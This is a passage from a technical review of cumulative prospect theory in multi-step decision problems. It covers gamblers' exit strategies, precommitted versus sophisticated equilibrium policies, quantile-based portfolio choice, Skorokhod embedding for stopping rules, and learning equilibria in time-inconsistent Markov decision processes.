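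Other plans rely more on memory. In *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles* (Hu and Zhou, 2026), the gambler tracks their highest winnings so far. They keep playing while they are only slightly below that peak, toss a coin at intermediate distances and leave once they have fallen far enough. When the odds are worse, the gambler tolerates only smaller losses, and if the odds are bad enough, they do not enter.

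### Obeying the coin

All these plans require the agent to act on the result of the coin toss. Tse explicitly assumes that even the naive agent, which cannot bind its later selves, can commit its present self to that result.

The two-round game shows why following the coin takes real commitment. Heads means play and tails means go home, and before the toss the agent values tossing the coin at 0.033. Once the coin has landed, if the agent considers only what can still happen, playing is worth 0.025 after heads and going home is worth 0 after tails, but another toss is worth 0.033 in either case. The agent would therefore rather toss again whatever the result. If it does so only after heads, each extra toss halves its chance of playing, and if it does so after either result, it never decides.

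This is the same inconsistency as in the $3,000 game, but here it arises between the toss and the action. Machina's agent avoids it, just as the mother in his example refuses a second toss. For an agent that ignores past risks, the coin works only if something prevents a second toss. One solution is to have a device both draw the random number and carry out the action, as a program does when it samples from a stochastic policy.

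People sometimes randomise on purpose. Hu and colleagues cite experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva in which subjects faced the same question three times in a row and often changed their answers, and a significant share paid for a coin flip to choose for them. But psychologists also explain such behaviour by a wish to avoid regret or responsibility, so it does not support CPT in particular.

An agent's willingness to randomise limits how well anyone can predict a single action. In Tse's two-round example, an observer who knows the agent's preferences and the odds exactly can say only that it will enter with probability 0.47. Two identical agents may act differently, and one agent may act differently on two evenings without having changed its mind, so testing the predicted probability takes many repetitions. But in Barberis's five-round game, the probabilities of leaving are so small that predicting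 "play on" will almost always be right.

Different plans can produce the same distribution of results, so knowing the best distribution does not determine what the agent does next. In the example with thresholds of $10 and $30, an agent that tossed its coin at the start and drew $30 continues past $10, while one that waits to toss until it reaches $10 may stop there. Henderson, Hobson and Zeng discuss a related problem in inferring preferences from behaviour. In their setting, an expected-utility maximiser can always use fixed thresholds and so stop only at a new high or a new low. Stopping at a level the process has already visited is inconsistent with that model. But an agent that stops only at new highs and lows may still be weighting probabilities, using thresholds it drew at random before it began.

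## Computing precommitted plans by choosing a distribution

Two plans that produce the same distribution of final results have the same CPT value. This makes a gambler's next move harder to predict but the best plan much easier to compute, because a precommitted agent can first find the best distribution it could obtain and then look for any plan that produces it.

The obvious alternative is to try every plan, as Barberis did for his five-round casino. With T rounds, the gambler faces T(T + 1)/2 decision points, so there are 2^(T(T+1)/2) ways to mark them "play" or "leave". Hu and colleagues timed this search on a desktop computer and compared it with a method that chooses a distribution:

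| Rounds | Ways to mark the tree | Trying every plan | Choosing a distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,768 | 39 seconds | 205 seconds |
| 6 | 2.1 million | 771 seconds | 220 seconds |
| 7 | 268 million | 27 hours | 280 seconds |
| 8 | 69 billion | 300 days (estimate) | 350 seconds |

Exhaustive search was faster for five rounds but ran out of storage for eight. The method of choosing a distribution solved 20 rounds in 29 minutes and 50 rounds in about seven hours. It also covers plans that use coin tosses.

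### Three steps

The method has three steps:

1. Write the CPT value as a function of the distribution of the final result alone.
2. Describe all the distributions that some plan can produce.
3. Find the best of these distributions, and then a plan that produces it.

The first step needs only the CPT formula, and in a finite MDP the second needs only linear equations. The unknowns are the probabilities of being in state s at time t with accumulated reward z and taking action a. For each combination of s, t and z, these probabilities, summed over actions, must equal the total probability of reaching that combination from the previous time step. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations, given the starting state, correspond to a randomised policy.

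The third step is harder because the CPT value is not a concave function of these probabilities, so a local search may stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution overall. Researchers in mathematical finance have found that two kinds of problem, portfolio choice and optimal stopping, have enough structure to get around this.

### Portfolios and quantiles

*Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time* (Jin and Zhou, 2007) studies an investor who trades continuously until a fixed date and cares about final wealth. It assumes a complete market, in which some trading strategy reproduces any final payoff the investor can afford. The investor can therefore choose the payoff first and work out the trades afterwards. This gives a precommitted strategy, as does most dynamic portfolio research with probability weighting, according to *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization*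 (2020).

The pricing kernel ρ is today's price of $1 payable in a given market state, divided by the probability of that state. It is usually high in bad states, where an extra dollar is worth most. With initial wealth x₀, the investor can afford any payoff X for which E[ρX] = x₀.

Suppose for now that all payoffs are gains. Let G(p) be the quantile function of the payoff, meaning the level that the payoff stays below with probability p. An outcome at rank p has a probability of 1 − p of being beaten, so the slice of outcomes between p and p + dp gets the decision weight

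w⁺(1 − p) − w⁺(1 − p − dp) = w⁺′(1 − p) dp

Adding up the slices gives the CPT value

V⁺ = ∫₀¹ v(G(p)) · w⁺′(1 − p) dp

In the earlier formula, the unknown probabilities were inside w⁺, which is concave in one part and convex in another. Here the unknown G appears only inside v, which is concave for gains. The slope of the weighting function is a known number that multiplies the value at each rank. The problem is now a concave maximisation, for which standard methods exist.

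The budget constraint also simplifies, because the cheapest way to obtain a given distribution is to put its largest payoffs in the cheapest states. The cost is ∫₀¹ G(p) · Q(1 − p) dp, where Q is the quantile function of ρ. Once the investor knows the best G, this ordering determines the payoff in every state.

The remaining difficulty is that G must never decrease as p rises. For example, suppose good, middling and bad markets are equally likely, and a claim paying $1 only in that market costs $0.25, $0.33 and $0.42 today, respectively. An investor with $100, v(x) = √x and the 1992 weighting function gives the highest payoff a weight of 0.336, the middle one 0.177 and the lowest 0.487.

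Assigning these weights to the good, middling and bad markets and choosing the best payoff for each separately gives about $162, $26 and $121. But the weight of 0.487 belongs to the lowest payoff, which is now in the middling market. The calculation gives this portfolio a value of 10.5, but its true CPT value is only 8.7, less than the value of 10 from holding $100 in every state.

Jin and Zhou ruled out such cases by assumption. Xu (2014), in *A Note on the Quantile Formulation*, points out that their assumption excludes most weighting functions in use, including the 1992 function in the standard market model. He and Zhou (2011) relaxed the assumption enough to include that function. Xu's method needs no such assumption. It combines the weights and prices into a single curve and replaces that curve with its concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. The payoff is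 constant wherever the envelope lies above the original curve.

In the example, this merges the middling and bad markets into one block with a weight of 0.664 and a price of $0.75. The investor takes $174 in the good market and $75 in each of the others, a plan with a CPT value of 10.2. An expected-utility maximiser with the same value function would take $170 in the good market, $98 in the middling one and $60 in the bad one. The weighting therefore makes the investor take less in the middling market and more in the other two.

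### Joining gains and losses

Losses need different treatment, because v is convex there. An agent with such a value function would rather concentrate a loss than spread it thinly over many states. Jin and Zhou prove that an optimal payoff, if there is one, has the same loss in every losing state, and that those are the states where money is most expensive. This leaves only two numbers to choose: a threshold c for the pricing kernel and an amount x₊ to spend on gains. For each pair, the procedure is as follows:

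1. Spend x₊ on the best payoff that gives gains only in states where ρ is at most c, using the quantile method.
2. Raise the missing money, x₊ − x₀, by promising to pay a fixed sum in all other states. Here x₀ is the investor's wealth minus today's cost of the reference point.
3. Subtract the weighted value of the loss from that of the gain.

The investor then picks the pair with the highest total. In the three-state market, an investor who starts at the reference point could promise to pay $100 if the market is middling or bad. This raises $75, which buys a payoff of $300 in the good market. With all parameters at their 1992 medians, the gain adds 50.8 to the total and the loss subtracts 73.0, so the investor declines.

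### Problems with no best plan

If loss aversion were 1.5 instead of 2.25, the loss would subtract only 48.7 and the same bet would have a value of 2.2. Doubling the stakes multiplies the gain and loss parts by 2^0.88, or about 1.84, so the bet's value grows by the same factor. If the investor can borrow without limit, there is no best bet. Mathematicians call a maximisation problem ill-posed when its value has no finite upper limit, as here.

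For power value functions with equal exponents, Jin and Zhou derive a test under their assumption about prices and weights. For each threshold c, they compute k(c), the ratio of the weighted loss to the weighted gain it can pay for. This ratio is proportional to loss aversion. If k(c) is below 1 at any threshold, the problem is ill-posed. Otherwise, an investor who starts at the reference point buys no shares, while one who starts below it may gamble on a good market to recover.

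More loss aversion does not help if a payoff with a finite price has an infinite CPT value. In Jin and Zhou's example, v(x) = √x for gains, and w⁺(p) = p^(1/4) for probabilities up to one half. A payoff that exceeds x with probability (1 + x)⁻² then has a mean of 1 but an infinite CPT value. The weight on very large gains falls so much more slowly than their probability that the CPT integral diverges.

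The 1992 median parameters have the same defect, because the exponent of the value function, 0.88, is larger than 0.61, the exponent that governs the weighting of small probabilities of gain. A payoff that exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^(−1.2) has a mean of 5 and an infinite CPT value. Its price is finite in the standard market model, so an investor with these parameters has no best portfolio.

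Probability weighting can also prevent a problem from being ill-posed. Jin and Zhou show that an investor can pay for ever larger gains with huge losses in ever rarer states if the value of gains and the pricing kernel are both unbounded and the probabilities of losses are unweighted. Overweighting small probabilities of loss makes this less attractive. *Optimal Portfolio Choice for a Behavioural Investor in Continuous-Time Markets* (2012) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite optimum, apart from some borderline cases, when the value and weighting functions are built from powers.

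Jin and Zhou regard an ill-posed problem as a sign that the model is badly specified, since no real investor faces a choice without limits. The difficulty does not arise in a finite MDP with a fixed horizon, because the possible returns are bounded and some policy attains the highest CPT value.

### Stopping rules that produce a chosen distribution

Someone who can only decide when to stop cannot buy an arbitrary payoff, so the second step requires knowing which distributions a stopping rule can produce. For Brownian motion, the continuous version of a fair random walk, Skorokhod showed that a stopping rule can produce any distribution with a mean of zero and a finite variance. Finding a stopping rule that produces a given distribution is called Skorokhod embedding.

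The earlier example with a random upper threshold gives −$10 with probability 5/8, $10 with probability 1/4 and $30 with probability 1/8. The agent can get exactly the same distribution without a coin. The probability-weighted average of the two gains is $16.67, so the agent starts at zero and waits until the process reaches either −$10 or $16.67. The process reaches $16.67 first with probability 10/26.67 = 3/8. From there the agent waits for $10 or $30, and the process reaches $30 first with probability 1/3.

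*Optimal stopping under probability distortion* (Xu and Zhou, 2011) applies this idea to an agent choosing when to sell an asset whose price follows geometric Brownian motion. In almost every case, raising the price to a suitable power removes its trend. The stopping rules can then produce exactly those distributions of positive values whose mean is at most the starting value. The quantile formula applies again, with this limit on the mean as the budget.

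In one of their examples, the price has no trend and both functions are powers. Take v(x) = √x and w⁺(p) = p^0.8. From a starting price of $100, the best distribution is

G(p) = 60 · (1 − p)^(−0.4)

The agent has an even chance of selling above $79 and a 1% chance of selling above $379. Many stopping rules produce this distribution. A simple one is to sell as soon as the price is 40% below its highest level so far. If the price never rises above $100, the agent sells at $60, and if it peaks at $200, the agent sells at $120. With unweighted probabilities, the agent would sell immediately. If the exponent of the weighting function were below 0.5, the problem would be ill-posed.

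### Adding a deadline

Xu and Zhou let the agent wait as long as it likes before stopping. *Optimal stopping under probability distortions and law invariant coherent risk measures* (2015) observes that it was unclear whether their analysis would extend to problems with a deadline. In the casino model, a deadline limits which distributions the gambler can produce. He and colleagues proved that a gambler who can toss coins and has no deadline can produce any distribution over whole-dollar results with a mean of zero. With only two rounds of $1 bets, however, no plan gives a 50% chance of winning $2 and a 50% chance of losing $2.

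Hu and colleagues found the extra conditions that a deadline imposes. The conditions limit the average distance between the final result and each possible level of winnings. Each round can increase this distance only by a limited amount, so no strategy can produce a target distribution that is too spread out. With two rounds, the only condition is that the average distance from zero is at most $1, and the impossible distribution has an average distance of $2. With more rounds, each round's limits follow from those of the round before.

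A gambler with T rounds can then search over 2T numbers, the chances of winning and of losing at least $1, $2 and so on. The algorithm uses the best distribution to calculate a date for each level of winnings. If the gambler is at that level before its date, he plays on. If he is there on the date, he tosses a coin with a calculated bias to decide whether to stay, and if he is there after the date, he leaves.

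Hu and colleagues used a general-purpose solver, which can get stuck at a local optimum. The method also needs coin tosses, because without them the possible distributions don't form a convex set. For a gambler who cannot use a coin, they suggest solving the problem with coins and then rounding each probability of leaving to 0 or 1, a heuristic that may miss the best deterministic plan.

### Bets with unfavourable odds

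Without a deadline, the gambler's problem can be ill-posed even when the casino offers only fair bets. A gambler can plan to stop after winning $n or losing $1, and wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Under the 1992 median parameter estimates, the gain contributes a value that grows roughly as n^0.27, while the loss subtracts at most 2.25. The gain contributes about 12 when n = 9,999, and the plan's total value grows without bound as n increases.

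In their 2026 paper on unfair gambles, Hu and Zhou show that a house advantage usually removes this problem. Suppose the gambler wins each $1 bet with probability p below one half. The winnings S tend to fall, so embedding results for fair processes do not apply directly. But with ρ now standing for the odds ratio (1 − p)/p, the quantity ρ^S has no trend. For p = 0.49, a win multiplies it by 51/49 and a loss by 49/51, so its average multiplier is

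0.49 × (51/49) + 0.51 × (49/51) = 0.51 + 0.49 = 1

Hu and Zhou therefore embed the distribution of this transformed process and translate the resulting plan back into dollars.

The transformation also explains why the value becomes finite. Because ρ^S grows exponentially with winnings, the chance of reaching a distant target shrinks exponentially. At p = 0.49, the chance of winning $99 before losing $1 is about 1 in 1,300, compared with 1 in 100 at fair odds. Under the 1992 weighting function, the weight of a win shrinks faster than its value grows. The proof does not cover the weighting function that the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed, for which the problem may still be ill-posed.

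The main example uses α = 0.6 for gains and 0.8 for losses, a loss aversion of 1.05, and the weighting function w(p) = p^0.7 for both gains and losses. The best plan has a value of 0.063 at fair odds and 0.006 when the probability of winning each bet is 0.49. In the 0.49 game, the gambler plays for 5.3 rounds on average. He leaves after winning the first bet with probability 0.58, compared with 0.27 in the fair game. If his winnings have peaked at $5, he leaves for certain once they fall to $3, whereas in the fair game he stays until they fall to $2. When the probability of winning is 1/3, he does not enter.

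For the 1992 estimates, Hu and Zhou report that the gambler stays out when p is below 0.3563. This limit does not hold if he can use a coin to decide whether to enter. Their result for power weighting implies that a gambler enters at any odds if the exponent for gains is below the one for losses, as it is in the 1992 estimates. At p = 0.3, even a single $1 bet has a positive CPT value if the coin makes him play less than about once in 11 million tosses. Such a gambler would almost never play, so the limit remains a reasonable guide to behaviour.

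### A recursion over distributions

Although CPT has no Bellman recursion over ordinary states, it does have one if the "state" is an entire probability distribution. Let μ be the distribution, calculated at the start, of where the agent will be at time t and how much reward it will have collected. A decision rule d gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible situation at that time. Together, μ and d determine the next distribution, Φ(μ, d), with no randomness left. Therefore

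Wₜ(μ) = max_d Wₜ₊₁(Φ(μ, d))

At the final step, W(μ) is the CPT value of the accumulated reward. The recursion never averages the values of different outcomes, a step that probability weighting invalidates. Mean-field control, the theory of steering a large population of similar agents, uses recursions of this kind, with μ as the share of the population in each situation. Marthe and colleagues use a different recursion, which passes back the distribution of future reward from each state separately.

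Treating each distribution as a state produces an enormous number of states. Even with only ten combinations of state and accumulated reward, and probabilities rounded to whole percentages, there are about 4.3 trillion distributions. Each step also requires maximising over complete decision rules instead of single actions. Larger problems therefore need approximations, or gradient methods that search over policies directly.

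This recursion does not make the agent time-consistent either. In the $3,000 game, μ puts a probability of 0.25 on reaching the choice and 0.75 on having ended with nothing, so the recursion selects the gamble. If the agent reaches the choice and updates μ to put probability 1 on being there, the same recursion selects the sure sum.

To carry out the original plan, the agent has to keep using the distribution it calculated at the start, including the branch in which the game ended early, as Machina's agent does.

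## Equilibrium policies for agents who foresee their own changes

A sophisticated agent cannot keep using the probabilities it faced at the start, because each later self will use the probabilities it faces when it chooses. The agent therefore looks for an equilibrium policy, from which no self gains by deviating as long as the other selves follow it. When the number of steps is fixed, it can compute such a policy by working backwards, as the prospecting firm did, but it must keep track of more than one number at each step.

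### Backward induction with whole distributions

Let D(t, s, z) be the distribution of the final return for an agent that is in state s at time t, has collected a reward of z so far and follows the policy from then on. Let Dₐ(t, s, z) be the distribution if it takes action a once and follows the policy afterwards. The policy is an equilibrium if, for every t, s, z and a,

C(D(t, s, z)) ≥ C(Dₐ(t, s, z))

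where C is the CPT value. The algorithm follows from the definition:

1. At the final time H, D(H, s, z) gives the return z for certain.
2. One step earlier, mix the stored distributions for each action: Dₐ(t, s, z) = Σ P(s′, r | s, a) · D(t + 1, s′, z + r), summing over next states s′ and rewards r.
3. Apply the CPT formula to each of these distributions and choose the action with the highest value.
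4. Store the chosen action's distribution as D(t, s, z) and go back another step.

The ordinary Bellman recursion visits the states in the same order but stores only each state's value, and an earlier self could not compute its CPT weights from that value alone.

The two-round casino with fair $1 bets, α = 0.5, λ = 1 and a weighting parameter of 0.5 is small enough to solve by hand.

| Situation | If it leaves | Value | If it plays | Value | Choice |
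|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 ahead, one round left | $1 | 1 | $2 or $0, equally likely | 0.5 | Leave |
| $1 behind, one round left | −$1 | −1 | −$2 or $0, equally likely | −0.5 | Play |
| Start, two rounds left | $0 | 0 | $1 (1/2), $0 (1/4), −$2 (1/4) | −0.025 | Leave |

The sophisticated agent stays out. Nested valuation also works backwards, but it reduces the losing branch to a single number, its certainty equivalent of −$0.25, which would give entering a value of 0.177.

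The best deterministic plan for this game is to keep playing after a win and leave after a loss, which has a value of 0.025. Staying out is still an equilibrium, because several selves would have to change their actions at once to adopt the better plan, and each self controls only its own action. So although the recursion over distributions cannot optimise CPT, it finds a sophisticated agent's policy once the state includes accumulated reward.

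Computing that policy takes far less work than searching for the best precommitted plan. With 50 rounds there are 1,275 decision points, each requiring one comparison between two lists of at most 101 probabilities. In a general MDP, the amount of computation depends mainly on how many values the accumulated reward can take.

What an indifferent self does can change the answer. Suppose the same gambler is $1 behind with two rounds left, and plays. A win brings the gambler back to zero, where the next self is indifferent between leaving and playing the last round. The present self values playing at −0.55 if the next self will leave and at −0.39 if the next self will play. Both policies are equilibria. When no self is indifferent, backward induction gives only one equilibrium.

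The definition must also state whether a self may deviate by randomising. At the 1992 median parameter estimates, a self at zero with one round left prefers leaving to playing, but slightly prefers playing with probability 1 in 60,000 to leaving for certain. A policy can therefore be an equilibrium when only deterministic deviations are allowed, but stop being one when randomised deviations are allowed too.

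### How a naive agent can reason its way to an equilibrium

The naive agent enters the two-round casino, leaves if it wins and keeps playing if it loses. If it foresees this behavior when deciding whether to enter, it values entering at −0.025 and stays out, as the sophisticated agent does.

Hu and Zhou turned this kind of reflection into an algorithm for stopping problems. In each round of reasoning, every self chooses its best action, assuming that later selves will act as they did in the previous round. They proved that with T periods the naive policy becomes the sophisticated one after at most T − 1 rounds. The two policies already agree at the last decision, and each round extends the agreement by at least one step. The reasoning can also start from other policies. In their examples, a gambler who begins by tossing a fair coin at every point reaches the sophisticated policy in two rounds.

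They also proposed the number of rounds of reasoning as a measure of how time-inconsistent an agent is. In a five-round casino with α = 0.9, λ = 1.5 and a weighting parameter of 0.5, the naive gambler enters, then mostly stops when ahead and continues when behind. After one round of reasoning it stays out of the casino, and after a second it reaches the sophisticated policy. With α = 0.5 and a weighting parameter of 0.9, one round is enough. Hu and Zhou conclude that stronger probability weighting requires more rounds of reasoning, but the two examples also differ in α. In the second example, the naive gambler stays out for certain, yet after reasoning it enters with a small probability. The naive gambler could also have chosen that randomized plan, so one of the two numerical searches probably missed the best answer. Without randomization, the naive and sophisticated policies in this example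 are identical from the start.

### When there is no last decision

Backward induction needs a final step and a best action at each step. A best action always exists when there are finitely many actions. With a continuum of actions, a tiny change in today's choice may make a later self switch actions, which can leave today's self with no best action. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, cite a simple finite-horizon problem by Peleg and Yaari that has no deterministic equilibrium depending only on the current state, though it has equilibria that also depend on the history.

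An infinite horizon has no final step. The resulting difficulty is easiest to see in the example of a chore, a version of the present-biased stopping problem that Hu and Zhou also study. The chore costs 10 today, each day of delay adds 1.5, and the person multiplies all future costs by 0.8. Viewed from today, doing it tomorrow costs 0.8 × 11.5 = 9.2 and doing it in two days costs 0.8 × 13 = 10.4. The person would therefore most like to do it tomorrow, but would rather do it today than in two days.

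With a deadline, backward induction gives a policy of acting on every second day, counting back from the last. Without a deadline, no deterministic rule that ignores the date is an equilibrium, because today's self prefers to wait if later selves always act, and prefers to act if they never do. A randomised rule in which every self acts with probability 0.6 is an equilibrium, because waiting then means an expected delay of 1/0.6 days and costs 0.8 × (10 + 2.5) = 10, the same as acting now.

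Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a randomised equilibrium exists very generally for MDPs with finitely many states and any reasonable discount function. They first add a small bonus for randomness (entropy) to the reward. Each self then has exactly one best response, which chooses action a with a density proportional to

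exp[(immediate reward of a + expected later value) / η]

where η is the size of the bonus. A fixed-point theorem gives an equilibrium of this modified problem. As η shrinks to zero, a sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original one. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, extended the method to infinitely many states, unbounded rewards and rewards that depend on when and where the agent evaluates them.

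Neither theorem covers CPT, because both assume that a self's objective is an expected sum of rewards. A self with that objective who is indifferent between two actions is also indifferent between all mixtures of them. A CPT agent may value $2,270 and an 80% chance of $4,000 equally and still prefer either one to a coin toss between them. Its best responses are then two separate points, but the usual fixed-point theorems require a set without gaps. The exponential formula also relies on averaging the values of actions. CPT equilibria may well exist in many infinite problems, but proving this requires a different argument.

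### Why continuous time needs a limit

If an investor can trade at every instant, changing the portfolio for one instant has no effect on final wealth. Applied literally, the definition would make every policy an equilibrium. Ekeland and Lazrak solved this by letting the present self control a short interval and then shrinking the interval. Let J(π) be the value of a policy and J(π^ε) its value when the agent does something else for a time ε and then returns to π. Hu and Zhou, in their 2025 paper on dividends, write the condition as

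lim inf [J(π) − J(π^ε)] / ε ≥ 0 as ε → 0

for every possible deviation. Dividing by ε keeps the comparison from vanishing together with the interval. But the test overlooks any gain that shrinks faster than ε, such as one proportional to ε², so it is somewhat weaker than the definition for discrete steps.

Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci developed this approach into a general theory, first for discrete time and later for continuous time. Their extended Bellman equations cover objectives that combine expected rewards, which may depend on the time and state of evaluation, with a nonlinear function of the expected final state. Non-exponential discounting and the trade-off between mean and variance fit this form, but CPT does not because it transforms the probability of every possible level of the return.

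Probability weighting also makes the limit harder to take. A deviation lasting ε changes the probability of exceeding each wealth level by an amount roughly proportional to ε, and the weight changes by that amount times the slope of w. The 1992 function has an infinite slope at 0 and 1, so one has to prove that the total effect on extreme outcomes is finite. Hu, Jin and Zhou (2020) did this in *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time* for investors with rank-dependent utility, which uses cumulative weights as CPT does but has no reference point and a utility function that is concave throughout.

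A second problem appears near the horizon. An investor with γ = 0.61 values a small, normally distributed gamble with a mean of zero at about −0.264 times its standard deviation. Suppose shares earn, on average, 0.4 of their annual standard deviation in a year. Over a fraction τ of a year the expected gain is 0.4τ and the standard deviation √τ, in the same units, so a small holding is attractive only if

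0.4τ > 0.264√τ

which requires τ to be above 0.44, a little more than five months. If this investor can trade every month, it will hold no shares in the last month. In the month before, it knows that it will hold none later, so it faces the same one-month gamble and declines that as well. The argument runs back to the start, with the same result as the never-starting theorem.

The existence theorem of Hu, Jin and Zhou excludes this case because it requires the dislike of small gambles to fade quickly enough as the horizon approaches, in line with the inequality above. The 1992 weighting function with a fixed parameter below 1 violates this condition, so Hu, Jin and Zhou let the parameter rise to 1 at the horizon. They cite evidence that people's probability weighting varies over time, but the theorem requires the weighting to disappear specifically at the horizon.

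Where the theorem applies, the equilibrium is surprisingly simple. The investor behaves like an expected-utility maximiser in a market whose reward for risk has been multiplied by a factor that may change over time. That factor depends on the market and the weighting function but not on the utility function. In one of their examples, the weighting function is

w(p) = N(N⁻¹(p) / √2)

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a 1% chance into a weight of 5% and leaves 50% unchanged, so the investor has no special dislike of small symmetric gambles. In effect, it treats a normal gamble as if the standard deviation were √2 times as large, which doubles the variance. The factor is one half at all times, and with exponential utility the investor holds half as many shares as it would without weighting. Hu, Jin and Zhou found this equilibrium by guessing the form of final wealth and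 checking it, so there may be others.

### Many equilibria in stopping problems

For stopping problems in continuous time, Huang and colleagues avoid the division by ε. They start from any rule that labels each price "stop" or "continue". At each price, the present self compares stopping now with continuing until the price next reaches one labeled "stop". It chooses the better action, or keeps the old label if the two are equally good. Doing this at every price gives a new rule, and repeating the procedure gives a sequence of rules.

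They proved that when one continuously moving quantity describes the state, as with a single asset price, this sequence always converges to an equilibrium. Every equilibrium can also be reached this way, at least by starting from the equilibrium itself. The proof relies on continuous time, in which a self that tries to continue at a price labelled "stop" immediately returns to a "stop" price. That self is indifferent, so the label stays and the set of "stop" prices can only grow. The theorem needs mild conditions on the objective, which Huang and colleagues verified for CPT's probability weighting with non-negative payoffs, and so without losses.

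Because a label never changes back from "stop", the starting rule matters. Take their option to buy an asset for $100, with the milder weighting function w(p) = ½(p² + p). If later selves will exercise at a price b between $100 and $300, waiting is better than exercising at every price below b, so each of these thresholds is an equilibrium. If the starting rule is instead to wait for some b above $300, selves at prices above

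200b / (b − 100)

prefer to exercise now. A starting threshold of $600 thus falls to $240 after one round of reasoning and then stays there. At a price of $150, the self values the equilibria quite differently:

| Later selves exercise at | Value of waiting at $150 |
|---|---|
| $200 | 65.6 |
| $240 | 71.1 |
| $300 | 75.0 |

Choosing among these threshold equilibria is easy, because every self that is still waiting prefers $300 to any lower threshold. Ekeland and Lazrak use a similar idea in a model of successive governments that decide how much to save. The model has many equilibria, each leading to a different long-run capital stock, because the governments cannot coordinate their expectations. Ekeland and Lazrak select the equilibrium that all the governments would agree on, which leads to the largest stock.

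The chore without a deadline shows that a person's successive selves cannot always agree on an equilibrium. Besides the randomised rule, there is an equilibrium in which the person acts on even days and another in which they act on odd days. On an even day, today's self prefers the second, which leaves them worse off by 9.2 rather than 10. If the chore is still undone tomorrow, tomorrow's self will prefer the first. The definition of equilibrium cannot settle this disagreement, so predicting what the person does requires a theory of what each self expects the others to do.

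### Learning an equilibrium from experience

All these methods assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) adapted them to an agent that has to learn from experience. Standard policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and each round makes the policy at least as good as before at every state. This guarantee fails under time inconsistency because a change that benefits the agent's later self may hurt its earlier self.

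Their backward policy iteration updates the last decision first and works back to the start, so each self responds to later choices that have already been updated. A new policy counts as better if it improves on the old one at the latest step where the two differ, even if earlier selves are worse off. They used this ordering to prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the algorithm stops at an equilibrium after finitely many rounds. They derived two learning algorithms from backward policy iteration, one for continuous actions and one resembling Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. They tested both on a portfolio problem with a mean-variance objective.

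Policy iteration that updates all selves at once can fail to converge even when the model is known. In an example by Cao and Wang, an agent pays 2 in every period it stays in a bad state and 6 in the period it leaves. It roughly halves all future costs and discounts them by only 1% per period. If later selves will leave, the future costs about 3 from today's viewpoint, less than the extra 4 for leaving now, so every self decides to stay. If later selves will stay, the future costs about 51, so every self decides to leave. The iteration alternates between staying and leaving forever, although an equilibrium exists. Cao and Wang proved that it converges exponentially fast when discounting is strong enough. A larger entropy bonus speeds up convergence but leaves the result further from an equilibrium of the original problem.

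Other recent work has similar limits. *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025) trained competing investors on simulated prices and came close to the theoretical equilibrium with suitable initial values. It warns that, because updates are not guaranteed to improve the policy, errors in one update damage the next more than in ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes results more sensitive to the choice of parameters. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on continuous-time problems as very limited and notes that the random policies normally used for exploration cause conceptual and technical difficulties in these problems.

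None of these learning methods was designed for CPT. One could extend backward policy iteration to CPT by starting at the last decision, estimating the whole distribution of returns for each action, and applying the CPT formula to the estimates. Rare outcomes would be a serious difficulty. With γ = 0.61, a 1-in-1,000 gain has a weight of 0.0145, more than fourteen times its probability, yet a learner that tries an action 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. If the learner picks the wrong action at a late state as a result, the error also distorts the return distributions that its earlier selves use.

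## Applying prospect theory at each step instead of to the whole return

The sophisticated agent has to pass a whole distribution of returns back from each step to the one before. The nested agent passes back a single number, so it can use a recursion over states:

V(s) = maxₐ CE[ r + βV(s′) ]

Here β is the discount factor, and CE is the certainty equivalent, under CPT, of a one-step gamble whose outcomes are the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Replacing CE with an ordinary expectation gives the usual Bellman recursion. The conversion to a certainty equivalent matters because, if the agent passed back raw CPT values with a loss aversion of 2.25, a sure loss of $1 would count as 2.25 one step earlier and as 5.06 two steps earlier.

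### When the recursion has a single solution

With a fixed number of steps, the main requirement for working backwards is monotonicity, meaning that improving some outcomes of a gamble never lowers its value. CPT is monotone because its value and weighting functions are increasing, so working backwards finds the best policy. Monotonicity also means the nested valuation passes Cohen and Elliott's test for time consistency.

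If the problem has no last step, the recursion defines V in terms of itself and could have several solutions. The usual way to rule this out is to show that the recursion is a contraction. Suppose two candidate solutions differ by at most d, and so by at most βd after discounting. If adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by no more than that amount, the difference is still at most βd after one pass through the recursion, and repeated passes shrink it to zero. There is then only one solution, and the best action depends on the state but not on the date.

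With a linear value function, CPT meets this condition when all outcomes are gains or all are losses, but it can violate the condition when a gamble mixes the two. Suppose an agent can walk away with nothing or bet on a fair coin, winning $24 or losing $10. After each bet, it faces the same choice again. The agent has β = 0.9, a loss aversion of 2.25 and the 1992 weighting functions. If the next choice is worth nothing, the bet's CPT value is 0.4206 × 24 − 2.25 × 0.4540 × 10, or about −0.1. The agent therefore walks away, so V = 0 is a solution.

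But V = 43 is also a solution. The next choice then adds 0.9 × 43 = 38.7 to both outcomes, which become $62.70 and $28.70. Neither is a loss any more, so loss aversion has no effect, and the bet is worth 28.7 + 0.4206 × 34 = 43. The agent therefore plays forever under this solution, whereas it leaves under V = 0. A deadline would remove the ambiguity, since working back from the last round gives V = 0.

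### From cautious agents to prospect theory

Andrzej Ruszczyński developed nested valuations for risk-averse agents in MDPs in 2010. *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Lin, 2013) summarises Ruszczyński's conditions on the one-step valuation. They include monotonicity, translation (adding a sure amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the value), positive homogeneity (doubling every outcome doubles the value) and convexity, which expresses a preference for diversification. Dynamic programming solves the nested problem under these conditions. CPT generally violates convexity, and it violates translation when the outcomes include both gains and losses.

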